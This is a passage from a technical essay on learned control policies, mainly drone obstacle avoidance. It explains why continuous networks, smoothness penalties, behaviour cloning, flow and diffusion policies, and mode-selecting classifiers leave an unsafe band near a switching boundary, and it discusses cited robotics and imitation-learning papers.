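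Two further assumptions limit the theorem's usefulness for safety. It requires the objective to vary continuously with the outcome, but a count of collisions jumps when the drone's path just touches the trunk. It also assumes that training finds the best network of a given size.

### Why training is slow to make a transition steep

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the error. For the ramp above, the mean squared error is 1/(6L) m², so increasing L lowers it at a rate of 1/(6L²). The gradient with respect to L is therefore 100 times smaller at L = 100 than at L = 10. If gradient descent adjusts L directly with a fixed step size, reaching a ramp ten times steeper takes about a thousand times as many steps. If L is the product of two equal weights, as in a simple two-layer network, it takes about a hundred times as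 many. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale their steps according to recent gradients, reduce this slowdown.

The training data set a firmer limit on the slope. Suppose the closest examples lie 2 mm to the left and right of the centre line. A ramp with L = 500 rises from −1 to +1 m between them and fits both exactly, so a steeper ramp can't lower the training error. The unsafe band is then 2.4 mm wide and contains no training examples.

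Recorded flights contain few examples so close to the boundary, because a competent pilot leaves it quickly. If flights start evenly across the corridor, 0.5% of them begin within 1 cm of the centre line. A pilot who moves sideways at 0.33 m/s leaves that zone after 0.015 seconds on average, so only about 0.0025% of total flight time is spent there. Demonstrations in which pilots go opposite ways from the same spot flatten the transition further. Extra examples near the boundary help, but collecting them requires knowing where it is.

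Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, measured how abrupt switches affect the fit. They trained networks to reproduce optimal flight paths for a small quadcopter, using this cost:

(1 − ε) × flight time + ε × energy.

The optimal rotor commands change smoothly when ε = 1 (energy-optimal) but switch abruptly between minimum and maximum when ε = 0 (time-optimal), a pattern known as *bang-bang* control. In one example, the time-optimal path took 1.2 seconds and the energy-optimal path took 1.65 seconds. For each value of ε, the networks learned from 10,000 optimal paths with 199 points each.

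The mean control error on held-out data rose from 1.12% at ε = 1 to 1.43% at ε = 0.5, 3.35% at ε = 0.1 and 8.37% at ε = 0. Origer and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of switches and the steep slopes they create. At ε = 0.1 and ε = 0, the simulated quadcopter had difficulty staying stable, even without disturbances and with exactly the same physics used to compute the training paths. Origer and colleagues therefore put the largest tolerable error for nearly time-optimal flight at about 3.35%.

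This threshold does not isolate the effect of the jumps. A time-optimal quadcopter also tolerates less error than an energy-optimal one because rotors already at full speed have no power left to correct a mistake. Origer and colleagues note that more data, longer training and larger networks reduce the error, but a larger network runs more slowly on the drone's onboard computer.

### Do safe controllers have to be steeper?

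A theorem from May 2026 suggests that safety requirements can make a learning problem steeper even without an obstacle. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) ask how much the best controller changes with the task, rather than how much the action changes with the state. They compare a controller that handles disturbances safely with one that ignores safety.

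Their theorem concerns a linear system, whose state x follows

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ,

where u is the command and w a disturbance. The reward is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, and the task is the matrix Q, which sets how costly each deviation from zero is. For each Q, let K_unsafe(Q) be the controller that maximises expected reward under random disturbances with zero mean, and let K_safe(Q) be the one that does best against the worst disturbance of limited total size. Under some technical conditions, the Lipschitz constants of the two maps satisfy

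Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe).

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the extremes of A, B and R coincide in a single direction. The factor can be arbitrarily large, but it can also fall below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe map is steeper.

The difference shows in the one-dimensional system xₜ₊₁ = 0.1xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, with a cost of qx² + u² at each step. Both controllers have the form u = −κx. As q rises from 0 to 0.09, the ordinary κ rises only from 0 to about 0.008, because most of any deviation disappears by itself at the next step. The safe κ rises from 0 to 0.1, where it cancels the remaining deviation, because the worst disturbance keeps pushing in the same direction. The steepest slopes of the two maps from q to κ differ by a factor of 11, although the theorem guarantees a factor of only about 1.7.

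Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers and measured how much the agents' outputs differed from the teachers'. In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter had to fly to a given position. The safe teachers either avoided a set of forbidden cubes or were prepared for the worst possible push within a strength limit. In another, a small language model learned from a larger one to operate customer-management software, with or without rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address.

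| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | safe, avoids cubes | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | safe, resists pushes | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer software | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer software | unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On new tasks, the errors of the quadcopter agents with safe teachers were six to eight times as large as those of the agent with the unsafe teacher. On training tasks, their errors were about twice as large, but small in absolute terms. The scales differ between settings, and the numbers measure distance from the teacher, not collisions.

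The version with forbidden cubes is the closest to the drone and the tree. As the target moves sideways behind a cube, the shortest safe route can switch from one side of the cube to the other, so the map from task to action may contain jumps as well as steep slopes. The experiment does not distinguish between jumps and steep slopes, and the theorem covers only disturbances in linear systems without obstacles.

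### Penalties on steepness

Robot designers often limit steepness on purpose, because a steep policy amplifies sensor noise. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat each observation as the true state s plus noise ε. The speed at which the command a changes then satisfies

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ ‖dε/dt‖,

where the matrix J contains the slopes of the policy. The first term comes from the robot's own motion and the second from noise multiplied by steepness. Near the centre line, a drone policy with L = 100 can move its aim point by a whole metre when the measured position is off by 1 cm.

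*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) introduced two penalties that later work still builds on. The temporal penalty is the difference between the actions at consecutive states, and the spatial penalty is the difference between the actions at a state and at a randomly perturbed copy of it. In a simple tracking task, the best action was equal to the distance from the target, so a jump was plainly a mistake, unlike in the drone's task. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning produced a rule close to a step between two extreme values, and the system oscillated around the target. With the penalties, the rule came close to the correct straight line.

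On a real quadrotor, their controller drew 4.9 amperes on average, compared with 22.9 for an earlier learned controller, and its commands contained almost no high-frequency jitter. But it followed the pilot less accurately, with a mean error of 9.3 degrees per second compared with 5.2. The mean error was 14.9 with only the spatial penalty and 7.8 with only the temporal penalty.

Later methods limit the Lipschitz constant more directly. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch a vector. Each layer then has a constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network if its activation functions do. If the drone's network takes positions in metres and outputs speeds in metres per second, then k ≤ 1 and the band is at least 6 cm wide. Rescaling the inputs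 or outputs changes the limit, so the designer's choice of units affects the width of the band.

*Lipschitz-constrained policies* instead add a penalty during training. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, uses the form

E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² ],

where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to a mean action, this penalty is proportional to the average squared slope of the mean.

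We can calculate how such a penalty widens the drone's band. Suppose training minimises the squared error of the aim point plus λ times its squared slope, averaged over evenly spread starts. Near the centre line, the best compromise is

a(y) = ±(1 − e^(−|y|/√λ)),

with the plus sign on the right and the minus sign on the left. The aim point lies within 0.6 m of the trunk's centre whenever |y| < 0.92√λ, so the band is about 1.8√λ wide. With √λ = 1 cm this is 1.8 cm. Multiplying the penalty's weight by 100 makes the band ten times as wide, or 18 cm. In reinforcement learning, a large penalty for collisions would push the other way, but flights from within the band are rare and affect the average little.

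Mysore and colleagues' spatial penalty uses the distance between two actions, not its square. If starts are spread evenly in the corridor, the average distance between a(y) and a(y + δ) is δ times the total rise in the aim point, divided by the length of the corridor. This average is the same whether the aim point rises gradually from −1 to +1 m or jumps. The penalty therefore favours a smaller total rise, for example by aiming closer to the trunk, rather than a wider band.

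Several papers warn against smoothing too much. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, notes that extremely smooth functions sometimes cannot represent the best policy. His method compares actions only within a neighbourhood scaled to the distance between consecutive states. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises changes in the rate at which actions change, so a command can change quickly if it does so at a steady rate. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) keeps each action close to the one predicted from the previous state.

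Ahn and colleagues drop the spatial penalty and penalise only the squared difference between consecutive actions. They raise the penalty's weight steadily from zero during training, so that the policy can first learn what works. They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including walking, hopping and landing, with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. In all ten combinations, the commands were smoother and the average reward was higher than without a penalty. LipsNet++, which limits the Lipschitz constant in every direction, lowered the average reward in four of the five tasks with PPO, though results with SAC were mixed. None of these tasks has an obstacle with a safe path on either side, and failures from 0.07% of starts would barely change the average reward.

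A temporal penalty can in principle allow a jump, because two drones that start 2 mm apart and commit to opposite sides incur no penalty if each holds a steady speed. A spatial penalty would be large between those two starts. But Ahn and colleagues prove that if two states can lead to the same next state, the temporal penalty also limits how much their actions differ. Over all such pairs, weighted by how often they occur, the average squared difference is at most twice the average temporal penalty. Without wind, the two drones move apart and never share a next state. If gusts can push them 5 cm sideways between decisions, they can reach the same next state, and the penalty then makes their commands more similar across the switching boundary.

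## Imitation from demonstrations that disagree

Engineers often train a policy to copy human pilots. In the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to output the recorded action for each recorded observation. Suppose the drone first sees the tree 3 m directly ahead. To pass more than 0.6 m from the centre of the trunk, the drone must turn by more than 11.3 degrees to either side. Half the pilots turn by +20 degrees and half by −20 degrees, and all pass safely, about 1.1 m from the centre.

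A network trained on squared error outputs one angle a for this observation. Its expected error is

½(a − 20)² + ½(a + 20)² = a² + 400,

which is lowest at a = 0, straight into the tree. Hitting the trunk scores 400, while copying either group of pilots exactly scores 800. More flights and a larger network don't help, because zero is the correct answer to the problem that training sets.

A policy trained on squared error learns the mean of the demonstrated actions. If a share p of the pilots turn right, the mean is 40p − 20 degrees, which is safe only if more than 78% of the pilots turn the same way. If 70% turn right, the drone turns right by 8 degrees and passes 0.42 m from the centre, which is too close. A policy trained on absolute error learns the median instead, which is the majority's 20-degree turn. If the pilots split evenly, however, every angle from −20 to +20 degrees minimises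 the absolute error.

This can also happen when the pilots start from different spots. Suppose each pilot aims to pass 1 m from the trunk's centre on the nearer side, but misjudges their own position by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. As the starting point moves from left to right across the centre line, the share of pilots who go right rises gradually, so the mean aim point also shifts gradually to the right. The mean lies within 0.6 m of the trunk's centre for every start within 8.4 cm of the line, which makes the unsafe band of starting points 17 cm wide. A network that minimises the squared error exactly reproduces this mean, so it has the same unsafe band even if its steepness is unlimited.

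The same thing happens on real robots. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a surgical robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model of the abdomen. There were two safe places to grasp, with a sensitive spot between them, and 45 demonstrations for each. A network trained by ordinary regression averaged the two and succeeded in none of its 20 trials.

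### Earlier ways to keep the answers apart

Christopher Bishop's *mixture density network* (1994) outputs a probability distribution instead of a single action. The network gives the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussian curves, and training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under their weighted sum. For the drone, training centres two curves at +20 and −20 degrees. A single curve would be centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and 43% of its samples would hit the tree. The drone still has to draw a sample or pick one of the two curves, because the mean of the mixture is 0 degrees, which would steer it into the tree. If each curve has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, about 4% of samples still hit the tree.

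In driving, demonstrations conflict at junctions because the camera image does not show which way the driver intends to go. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla et al., 2018) gives the network a command such as "turn left" along with the image, so that demonstrations with the same command agree. A navigation system can supply these commands at a junction, but not for which side of a tree to pass, since the route is the same either way.

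*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor that flew through forests and other cluttered places at up to 10 m/s. Its network outputs three candidate trajectories and a predicted collision cost for each. During training, the candidate closest to the demonstrated trajectory receives almost all of the correction, and the others receive the small remainder so that none stays untrained.

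In a simplified version with two candidates and a remainder of 5%, the candidate closer to the right-hand pilots minimises 0.95(a − 20)² + 0.05(a + 20)², which gives 18 degrees, and the other settles at −18 degrees. Both pass the tree safely, whereas a single output trained on the same flights gives 0 degrees. The drone still has to choose between the candidates, and its choice can jump from one to the other.

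Another approach, used by the two-armed robot policy ACT (2023), gives the network a hidden variable z that represents the style of the demonstration. During training, an encoder takes the recorded action and passes information about it to the decoder through z. A penalty with weight β keeps the encoder's values of z close to a fixed Gaussian distribution with mean zero. When the policy runs on the robot, there is no recorded action to encode, so ACT sets z to zero, which makes its output deterministic. Other policies of this kind draw z at random from the Gaussian.

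This penalty can bring the averaging back. To record which of two equally common sides the pilot took, z must carry ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information (one bit), which adds at least 0.69β to the loss. If β is too large, this increase outweighs the reduction in prediction error, so z carries no information and the decoder averages. On a simulated task with two routes around obstacles, Datres and colleagues measured a success rate of 97% at β = 0.01, 90% at 0.1, 17% at 0.31 and zero at 0.62. With four routes, the policy had already collapsed at β = 0.04. They consider ACT's default of β = 10 likely to produce policies with a single mode, although the critical value depends on the task and on how the error is scaled.

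### From noise to an action

Most recent work uses *generative policies*, which turn random noise and an observation into a sampled action. In *flow matching*, each training step has three parts:

1. Take a recorded action a and draw a random value z from a standard Gaussian.
2. Pick a time t between 0 and 1 and form the blend x = (1 − t)z + ta.
3. Adjust the network so that its output v(x, t), given the observation, comes closer to a − z, the velocity that carries z to a in one unit of time.

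To act, the policy draws a new z, starts at x = z and moves x in small steps at the velocity v until t = 1. The final x is the action. In practice, x is usually a short sequence of future actions, but a single angle is enough to show the mechanism.

Step 3 also uses squared error, so the network again learns an average, this time of velocities. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, point out that the variety in the output comes from the random starting point. The drone shows how this works. If we measure angles in units of 20 degrees, the pilots' actions are +1 and −1, and the velocity with the lowest squared error is

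v(x, t) = (â − x) / (1 − t), where â = tanh(t x / (1 − t)²).

Here â is the average of the pilots' actions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the blend x at time t. The table shows how two starting values change over ten steps of 0.1, with all values converted back to degrees.

| Time t | Start at +10° | Start at −2° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.2 | +8.1 | −1.6 |
| 0.4 | +7.0 | −1.4 |
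| 0.6 | +8.1 | −1.7 |
| 0.8 | +13.7 | −7.2 |
| 1 | +20.0 | −20.0 |

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise and contains no information about the side, so the network can only move both values towards the average, which is zero. Later the blend contains less noise, and a small offset from zero is strong evidence for one side. The tanh curve becomes very steep and pushes the two values apart. Half of all starting values end at +20 degrees and half at −20, the same split as among the pilots.

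*Diffusion* policies work similarly. During training, the program adds noise of varying strength to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict the clean action or the noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The diffusion policy that Datres and colleagues tested takes 100 steps, and their flow policy takes 10. Some diffusion samplers also add a little new noise at every step.

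If the starting value is exactly zero, it stays at zero and the drone hits the tree. Engineers sometimes fix this starting noise at zero to make a robot's behaviour repeatable. For a drone facing the tree head-on, this brings back the averaging that the random start was meant to avoid.

### How many samples fall in the gap

The finished action depends continuously on the noise, so a whole interval of starting values around zero, not just zero itself, must lead into the gap. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the action with respect to the noise, and let g be the width of the gap. With one noise variable, this interval has length at least g/K. If the options are equally likely, the interval lies at the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, so the share of samples in the gap is at least about 0.4 g/K when g/K is small. If only one pilot in ten goes left, the interval lies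 further out and the minimum share falls to about 0.18 g/K.

For the drone, g is 22.6 degrees, or 1.13 in units of 20 degrees. The ten-step sampler with the ideal velocity has K ≈ 4,460, and about one sample in 8,700 hits the tree. This requires a velocity slope of 890 in the last step. If the network learns the same velocity except that its slope never exceeds 10, K falls to about 12 and at least 3.9% of the samples hit the tree. Penalties on steepness therefore raise the share of bad samples from a generative policy, just as they widen the unsafe band of a deterministic one.

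Datres and colleagues prove a bound for any number of noise variables and any number of modes. They fix one observation and assume that

- the noise is a standard Gaussian,
- the finished action is a function of the noise with Lipschitz constant K, and
- any two modes are at least g apart.

Let N be the number of modes that each receive more than a share τ of the samples, and let B be the share that falls outside every mode. Then

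K · B ≥ (N − 1) · (g/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point below which a share τ of it lies.

In the proof, each mode corresponds to the set of noise values that the sampler maps to it. Any two of these sets must be at least g/K apart, since otherwise the sampler would stretch some distance by more than a factor of K. Thickening each set by just under g/(2K) therefore keeps the sets from overlapping, and the added layers lie outside all modes. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets with the same probability, a half-space gains the least when thickened, and this gives the least probability that each layer can have.

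For two equally likely modes, the bound is about 0.2 g/K, half the value from the direct calculation, because the proof includes the layer around only one of the two sets. Thickening one set by the full distance gives the direct calculation's value of 0.4 g/K in any number of dimensions. The bound also holds for samplers that add fresh Gaussian noise at every step, provided K measures the response to all the noise together.

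A companion result limits the number of modes:

N ≤ 1 + 2(√(2π)|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ) · K/g.

This is a much weaker restriction. With τ = 1%, sixteen modes require only K ≥ 0.03g. A sampler can easily reach every mode and still put many of its samples between them.

### Tests with known forks

Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with a known number of routes past the obstacles. The policy receives one image at the start and outputs the whole 60-point path, which it can't correct later. Each task has 1,000 demonstrations, spread over all the routes. The steepness in the last column is a measured lower bound on K, divided by the distance between routes.

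| Task | Routes | Regression | Diffusion | Flow | Flow steepness, K/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0% | 100% | 94% | 7.9 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0% | 89% | 91% | 17.7 |
| Corridor | 16 | 0% | 41% | 44% | 1.7 |
| Radial | 16 | 0% | 44% | 49% | 2.6 |

Regression never succeeded. The generative policies found nearly all the routes in every task, but on the two tasks with 16 routes most of their paths failed. To measure steepness, Datres and colleagues took pairs of noise values that led to different routes and moved in small steps along the line between them. In the first two tasks, the output switched routes with almost no invalid paths in between. In the other two, about half the intermediate values gave invalid paths. Random noise rarely falls on such a line, so these results don't show how often ordinary samples are invalid.

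The pattern fits the theorem but doesn't show that a lack of steepness caused the failures. The two harder tasks also have many more routes, with obstacles between neighbouring ones. Another policy in the comparison draws its hidden variable from a finite list of codes, so it can jump between routes without passing through intermediate values. It still succeeded only 52% of the time on each of the harder tasks, which suggests that many of the failures have other causes.

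Sampling does not remove the topological limits on continuous policies either. Once all the random numbers for a flight are fixed, the action is a continuous function of the observation. The speed-limited drone, which must use both sides of the tree, therefore has an unsafe band for every set of random numbers. Drawing new numbers for each flight moves the band, so a start that would always fail under one fixed set fails only occasionally, but starts that would have been safe under that set sometimes fail too.

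### Does representing several modes explain their success?

Generative policies became popular partly because researchers believed they succeeded by representing several modes. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with regression on 28 common benchmarks, mostly of robot arms handling objects. Earlier comparisons often gave the generative policy a more modern network, but Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both. They turned each flow model into a regression model by setting its noise and time inputs to zero.

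Regression then did about as well as flow on most tasks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a few, all of which demanded high precision, such as the insertion task Tool-Hang. There was no substantial difference on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, although this task was thought to require several modes because the robot can go round either side of the block.

Three further experiments support the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues sampled many actions from the flow policy in deliberately ambiguous situations, including one where the robot faced the T along its axis of symmetry. The samples formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

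They also replaced random sampling with zero noise or with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had belonged to different modes, the average should have fallen between them and failed.

| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 78% | 76% |

Finally, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations for Tool-Hang with ones from a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so the same state always led to the same action. Flow had beaten regression by 78% to 58% with the human demonstrations, and it beat regression by 72% to 64% with the new ones, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. They emphasise that a gap remains. Disagreement among the human demonstrators may still account for much of the original difference, though the new demonstrations may also have been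 easier to copy in other ways.

Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to the way that generative policies compute an action. These policies refine their output in several steps, training corrects every step, and noise in the training inputs teaches the network to improve imperfect guesses. To test this, they built a policy with only two steps and no randomness when it acts, the *minimal iterative policy*. For an observation o and recorded action a, training minimises

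‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²,

where z is Gaussian noise. The second input of π is a draft of the action, and the third tells the network which step it is performing. To act, the policy computes a first guess â₀ = π(o, 0, 0) and returns π(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9).

This policy performed roughly as well as flow while evaluating the network twice instead of nine times. On LIBERO-10, a set of long manipulation tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. In three settings from the most difficult tasks, its average success rates were 46%, 69% and 88%, compared with 40%, 73% and 70% for flow. A version with the noise but only one step did no better than regression, and one with two steps but no noise did worse.

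In the ideal case, where the network minimises its training error exactly, what the two-step policy does at the tree depends on how the pilots split. If they split evenly, the first guess is zero and the second step leaves it there, so the drone hits the trunk. If 51% go right, the first guess is +0.4 degrees, and the second step increases it to about +18.6 degrees. The policy is unsafe only if between 49.6% and 50.4% of the pilots go right, whereas ordinary regression is unsafe between 22% and 78%.

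This advantage will probably be smaller in practice. The second step is trained only on drafts close to +18 or −18 degrees, with noise of 2 degrees. A draft near zero is almost nine standard deviations away from both, so no examples train the network to change its output steeply there. A smooth network may interpolate and return something close to zero.

Pan and colleagues note that when experts take two different actions in the same state, regression predicts an action in between, but they argue that this rarely happens in the benchmarks. Observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few, so conflicting actions rarely come from nearly identical observations. A network can then fit both actions by changing its output quickly between the two observations. In Kitchen, where the robot can do its subtasks in various orders, deterministic policies produced about as many different orders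 over 1,000 runs as flow policies did.

For obstacle avoidance, this explanation changes the form of the problem but doesn't remove it, because a deterministic network that switches quickly between left and right still has an unsafe band. Pan and colleagues measured how steep the learned policies were by nudging the robot from recorded states into nearby ones and comparing each policy's outputs. The figures below are averages over 100 states.

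| Task and input | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, state | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, image | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, state | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, state | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-Hang, image | 1.65 | 1.37 |

Flow was less steep every time, so sharper switching does not explain its success. The paper also proves that if the actions for each observation have a single peak in a strong sense (a *log-concave* distribution) and the velocity has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the observation, then the finished action's Lipschitz constant is at most L√(1 + 1/κ), where κ is larger when the peak is narrower. Extra steps therefore can't make a flow policy arbitrarily steep in this case.

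We can't conclude much about a fork from either result, because the theorem excludes two separate peaks by assumption and an average over 100 states can hide one steep switch. For the drone, all that matters is how steeply the command changes where it crosses the gap.

In one of Pan and colleagues' Push-T illustrations, a flow policy that took few steps planned paths straight into the T, while one that took more steps went round the side. They interpret the second result as better *manifold adherence*, a tendency to stay close to the kinds of action that experts take in similar states. That tendency matters for obstacles whatever its cause, because no expert takes an action in the gap. They measured it by how much of an action can't be composed from expert actions at neighbouring states. But turns of +20 and −20 degrees can be combined into zero, so a low score would not show that the drone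 avoids the tree.

### Adding noise only at the fork

Jia and colleagues take a middle position. Their MARS policy, published in May 2026, uses randomness where the demonstrations diverge and behaves almost deterministically elsewhere. Its starting point is

(1 − w) × recent actions + w × Gaussian noise,

where a small network chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for each component of the action. Left to itself, training would push w towards zero, because recent actions are usually a better starting point than noise. An extra term therefore penalises starting points that vary less than the next actions do in demonstrations with similar recent motion. The weight also sets the number of steps, from one when w is near zero up to a fixed maximum.

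In a simulated navigation task with four passages between obstacles, a deterministic policy that starts from recent actions often got stuck near an obstacle. An ordinary flow policy sent 20, 24, 29 and 24 of 100 runs through the four passages. When Jia and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the policy's final output and the recorded action, the counts became 10, 36, 40 and 4. Such a penalty favours averages, and here it pulled the paths towards the two middle passages. MARS reduces this penalty wherever w is large.

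In another task, an agent crosses an intersection by either slowing down or speeding up. MARS used both options about as evenly as ordinary flow matching did, and it learned faster. Across the simulated tasks with several modes, the deterministic policy sometimes learned fastest but often failed completely on the same task.

On four tasks with real robots, MARS had an average success rate 16.67% higher than flow matching and took about 5 ms per decision instead of 28 ms. Jia and colleagues ran 10 trials per policy on at least two of these tasks, so the difference in success rates is uncertain. The demonstrations were split evenly between two modes, such as grasping a cup by its rim or by its handle. This makes the tasks a better test of forks than most benchmarks, though none has an obstacle between the two options.

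The bound on samples in the gap applies to MARS too. If the map from starting point to action has Lipschitz constant K, the map from noise to action has a constant of at most wK, so at least about 0.4 g/(wK) of the samples fall in the gap at an even fork. For the same K, this minimum share is five times as large at w = 0.2 as at w = 1. Jia and colleagues found that a smaller amount of noise often preserves all the modes, but they did not measure how many samples fall between them.

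MARS can also detect a fork where there is none. Two drones that have both been flying straight have the same recent motion, even if one has a tree clearly to its left and the other has a tree clearly to its right. Their next actions differ because the scenes differ, not because either drone has a free choice. MARS compares their recent motion, so it treats the different actions as a reason to add noise.

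Randomness can make control worse even where it is not dangerous. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* that small random differences between actions can build up into unstable contacts and uneven motion. They train a flow policy by reinforcement learning with random noise, then freeze it and train a second network to choose the noise from the state. On a simulated humanoid, this raised the average return from 197 to 223. The resulting policy is again deterministic. If both networks are continuous, its action is a continuous function of the state and must still cross the gap at the tree.

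### What benchmarks with few forks can settle

Pan and colleagues' comparison concerns typical robot tasks, and Datres and colleagues independently reached a similar result. They grouped nearby recorded states, clustered the actions that followed, and counted the clusters that held at least 2.5% of the probability. On their own navigation tasks, this gave 2.0, 4.0, 15.9 and 16.0 modes, almost exactly the true numbers. On five standard benchmarks, the average was between 1.00 and 1.23 modes.

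| Data | Modes over 10 actions | Modes over 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The two groups agree that common benchmarks contain few real forks, that regression does well on these benchmarks, and that it averages the demonstrated actions when a real fork occurs. Their evidence conflicts less than the titles suggest, because Pan and colleagues explain why generative policies do well on existing benchmarks, while Datres and colleagues mainly study what happens when demonstrations conflict.

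Benchmarks in which few states have more than one option can't show whether such states matter for obstacle avoidance. An average of 1.01 modes could mean that 1% of states have two options and the rest have one. A robot arm that hesitates in 1% of states may still finish its task, but a single bad decision may crash a drone. Such failures also barely change the overall success rate. If one flight in a hundred approaches a tree head-on and the policy always fails there, the rate falls by only one percentage point.

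A more informative test would start many flights near the switching boundary, with demonstrations on both sides, and count actions in the gap separately from other failures. It would also compare random noise with zero noise. The two did equally well on Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, but a flow policy that has learned both sides should do much worse with zero noise at an evenly balanced fork.

Even at a real fork, a policy does not always have to represent every mode. In the tissue-grasping experiment, one policy with a hidden variable learned to choose only one side and still succeeded in 85% of trials, because either side was acceptable from every starting position. Always choosing the same side would not work for the speed-limited drone.

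## Policies that choose an option first

The speed-limited drone must pass the tree on the left from some starts and on the right from others, so it needs a policy whose command can jump. A common design splits the decision in two. One part of the policy gives each option j a score sⱼ(x) in state x, for instance one score for "left" and one for "right". The policy takes the option i with the highest score and then computes the command for that option:

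π(x) = aᵢ(x), where i = arg maxⱼ sⱼ(x).

Each sⱼ and aⱼ can be an ordinary continuous network. The choice of i supplies the jump, so the topological theorems do not apply.

### What a wrong choice costs

No learned classifier matches the switching boundary exactly. Suppose the drone starts 5 cm to the right of the centre line and the policy chooses left. The drone still passes the tree safely, but it moves 1.05 m sideways to its aim point instead of 0.95 m, which makes its 15 m flight about 7 mm longer.

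An optimal policy switches between two options where their costs are equal. If each option's cost changes by at most c per metre, choosing the wrong option at distance d from this boundary adds at most 2cd to the cost. A classifier is most likely to choose wrongly near the boundary, where the error adds little cost.

Blending the two commands does not give this protection. A *softmax* policy weights each option in proportion to exp(sⱼ/ε) and averages the aim points. With scores of −y for left and y for right, and aim points at −1 and +1 m, the blended aim point is tanh(y/ε). It lies within 0.6 m of the trunk's centre whenever |y| < 0.69ε. This unsafe band is about 1.4ε wide, or 7 cm for ε = 5 cm, so it narrows as ε decreases but exists for every positive ε.

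A wrong choice does little harm only while both options are open. With one second left and a top sideways speed of 0.8 m/s, the drone can pass the tree on the right only if it is already to the right of −0.2 m. If the classifier outputs "right" at −0.25 m, the drone hits the tree.

The two options must also have equal cost at the boundary, and this can fail if the training examples come from an optimiser that finds only local optima. *CACTO-BIC* (2026), a method that combines reinforcement learning with trajectory optimisation, gives a one-dimensional example with two local minima. With a naive first guess, the optimiser reaches one minimum from some starting states and the other from the rest. The remaining cost jumps at the boundary between these two groups of states, so a classifier that copies the optimiser can make a high-cost mistake arbitrarily close to the boundary. The jump can also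 help training, because the network that estimates the remaining cost smooths it into a slope that the policy can follow from the worse group into the better one.

### A classifier with separate experts

Gao Tang and Kris Hauser tested the design in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, the 2018 paper with the quadcopter that flies above or below an obstacle. They computed many optimal trajectories offline and trained networks to predict the whole trajectory from the starting conditions. For each new problem, they started the optimiser from the solutions of several similar problems and kept the best result, to reduce the risk of poor local optima.

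They then sorted the trajectories into clusters, trained a classifier to predict the cluster, and trained a separate "expert" network on each cluster. In use, the classifier picks a single expert. A feedback controller follows the trajectory that expert predicts and corrects small errors.

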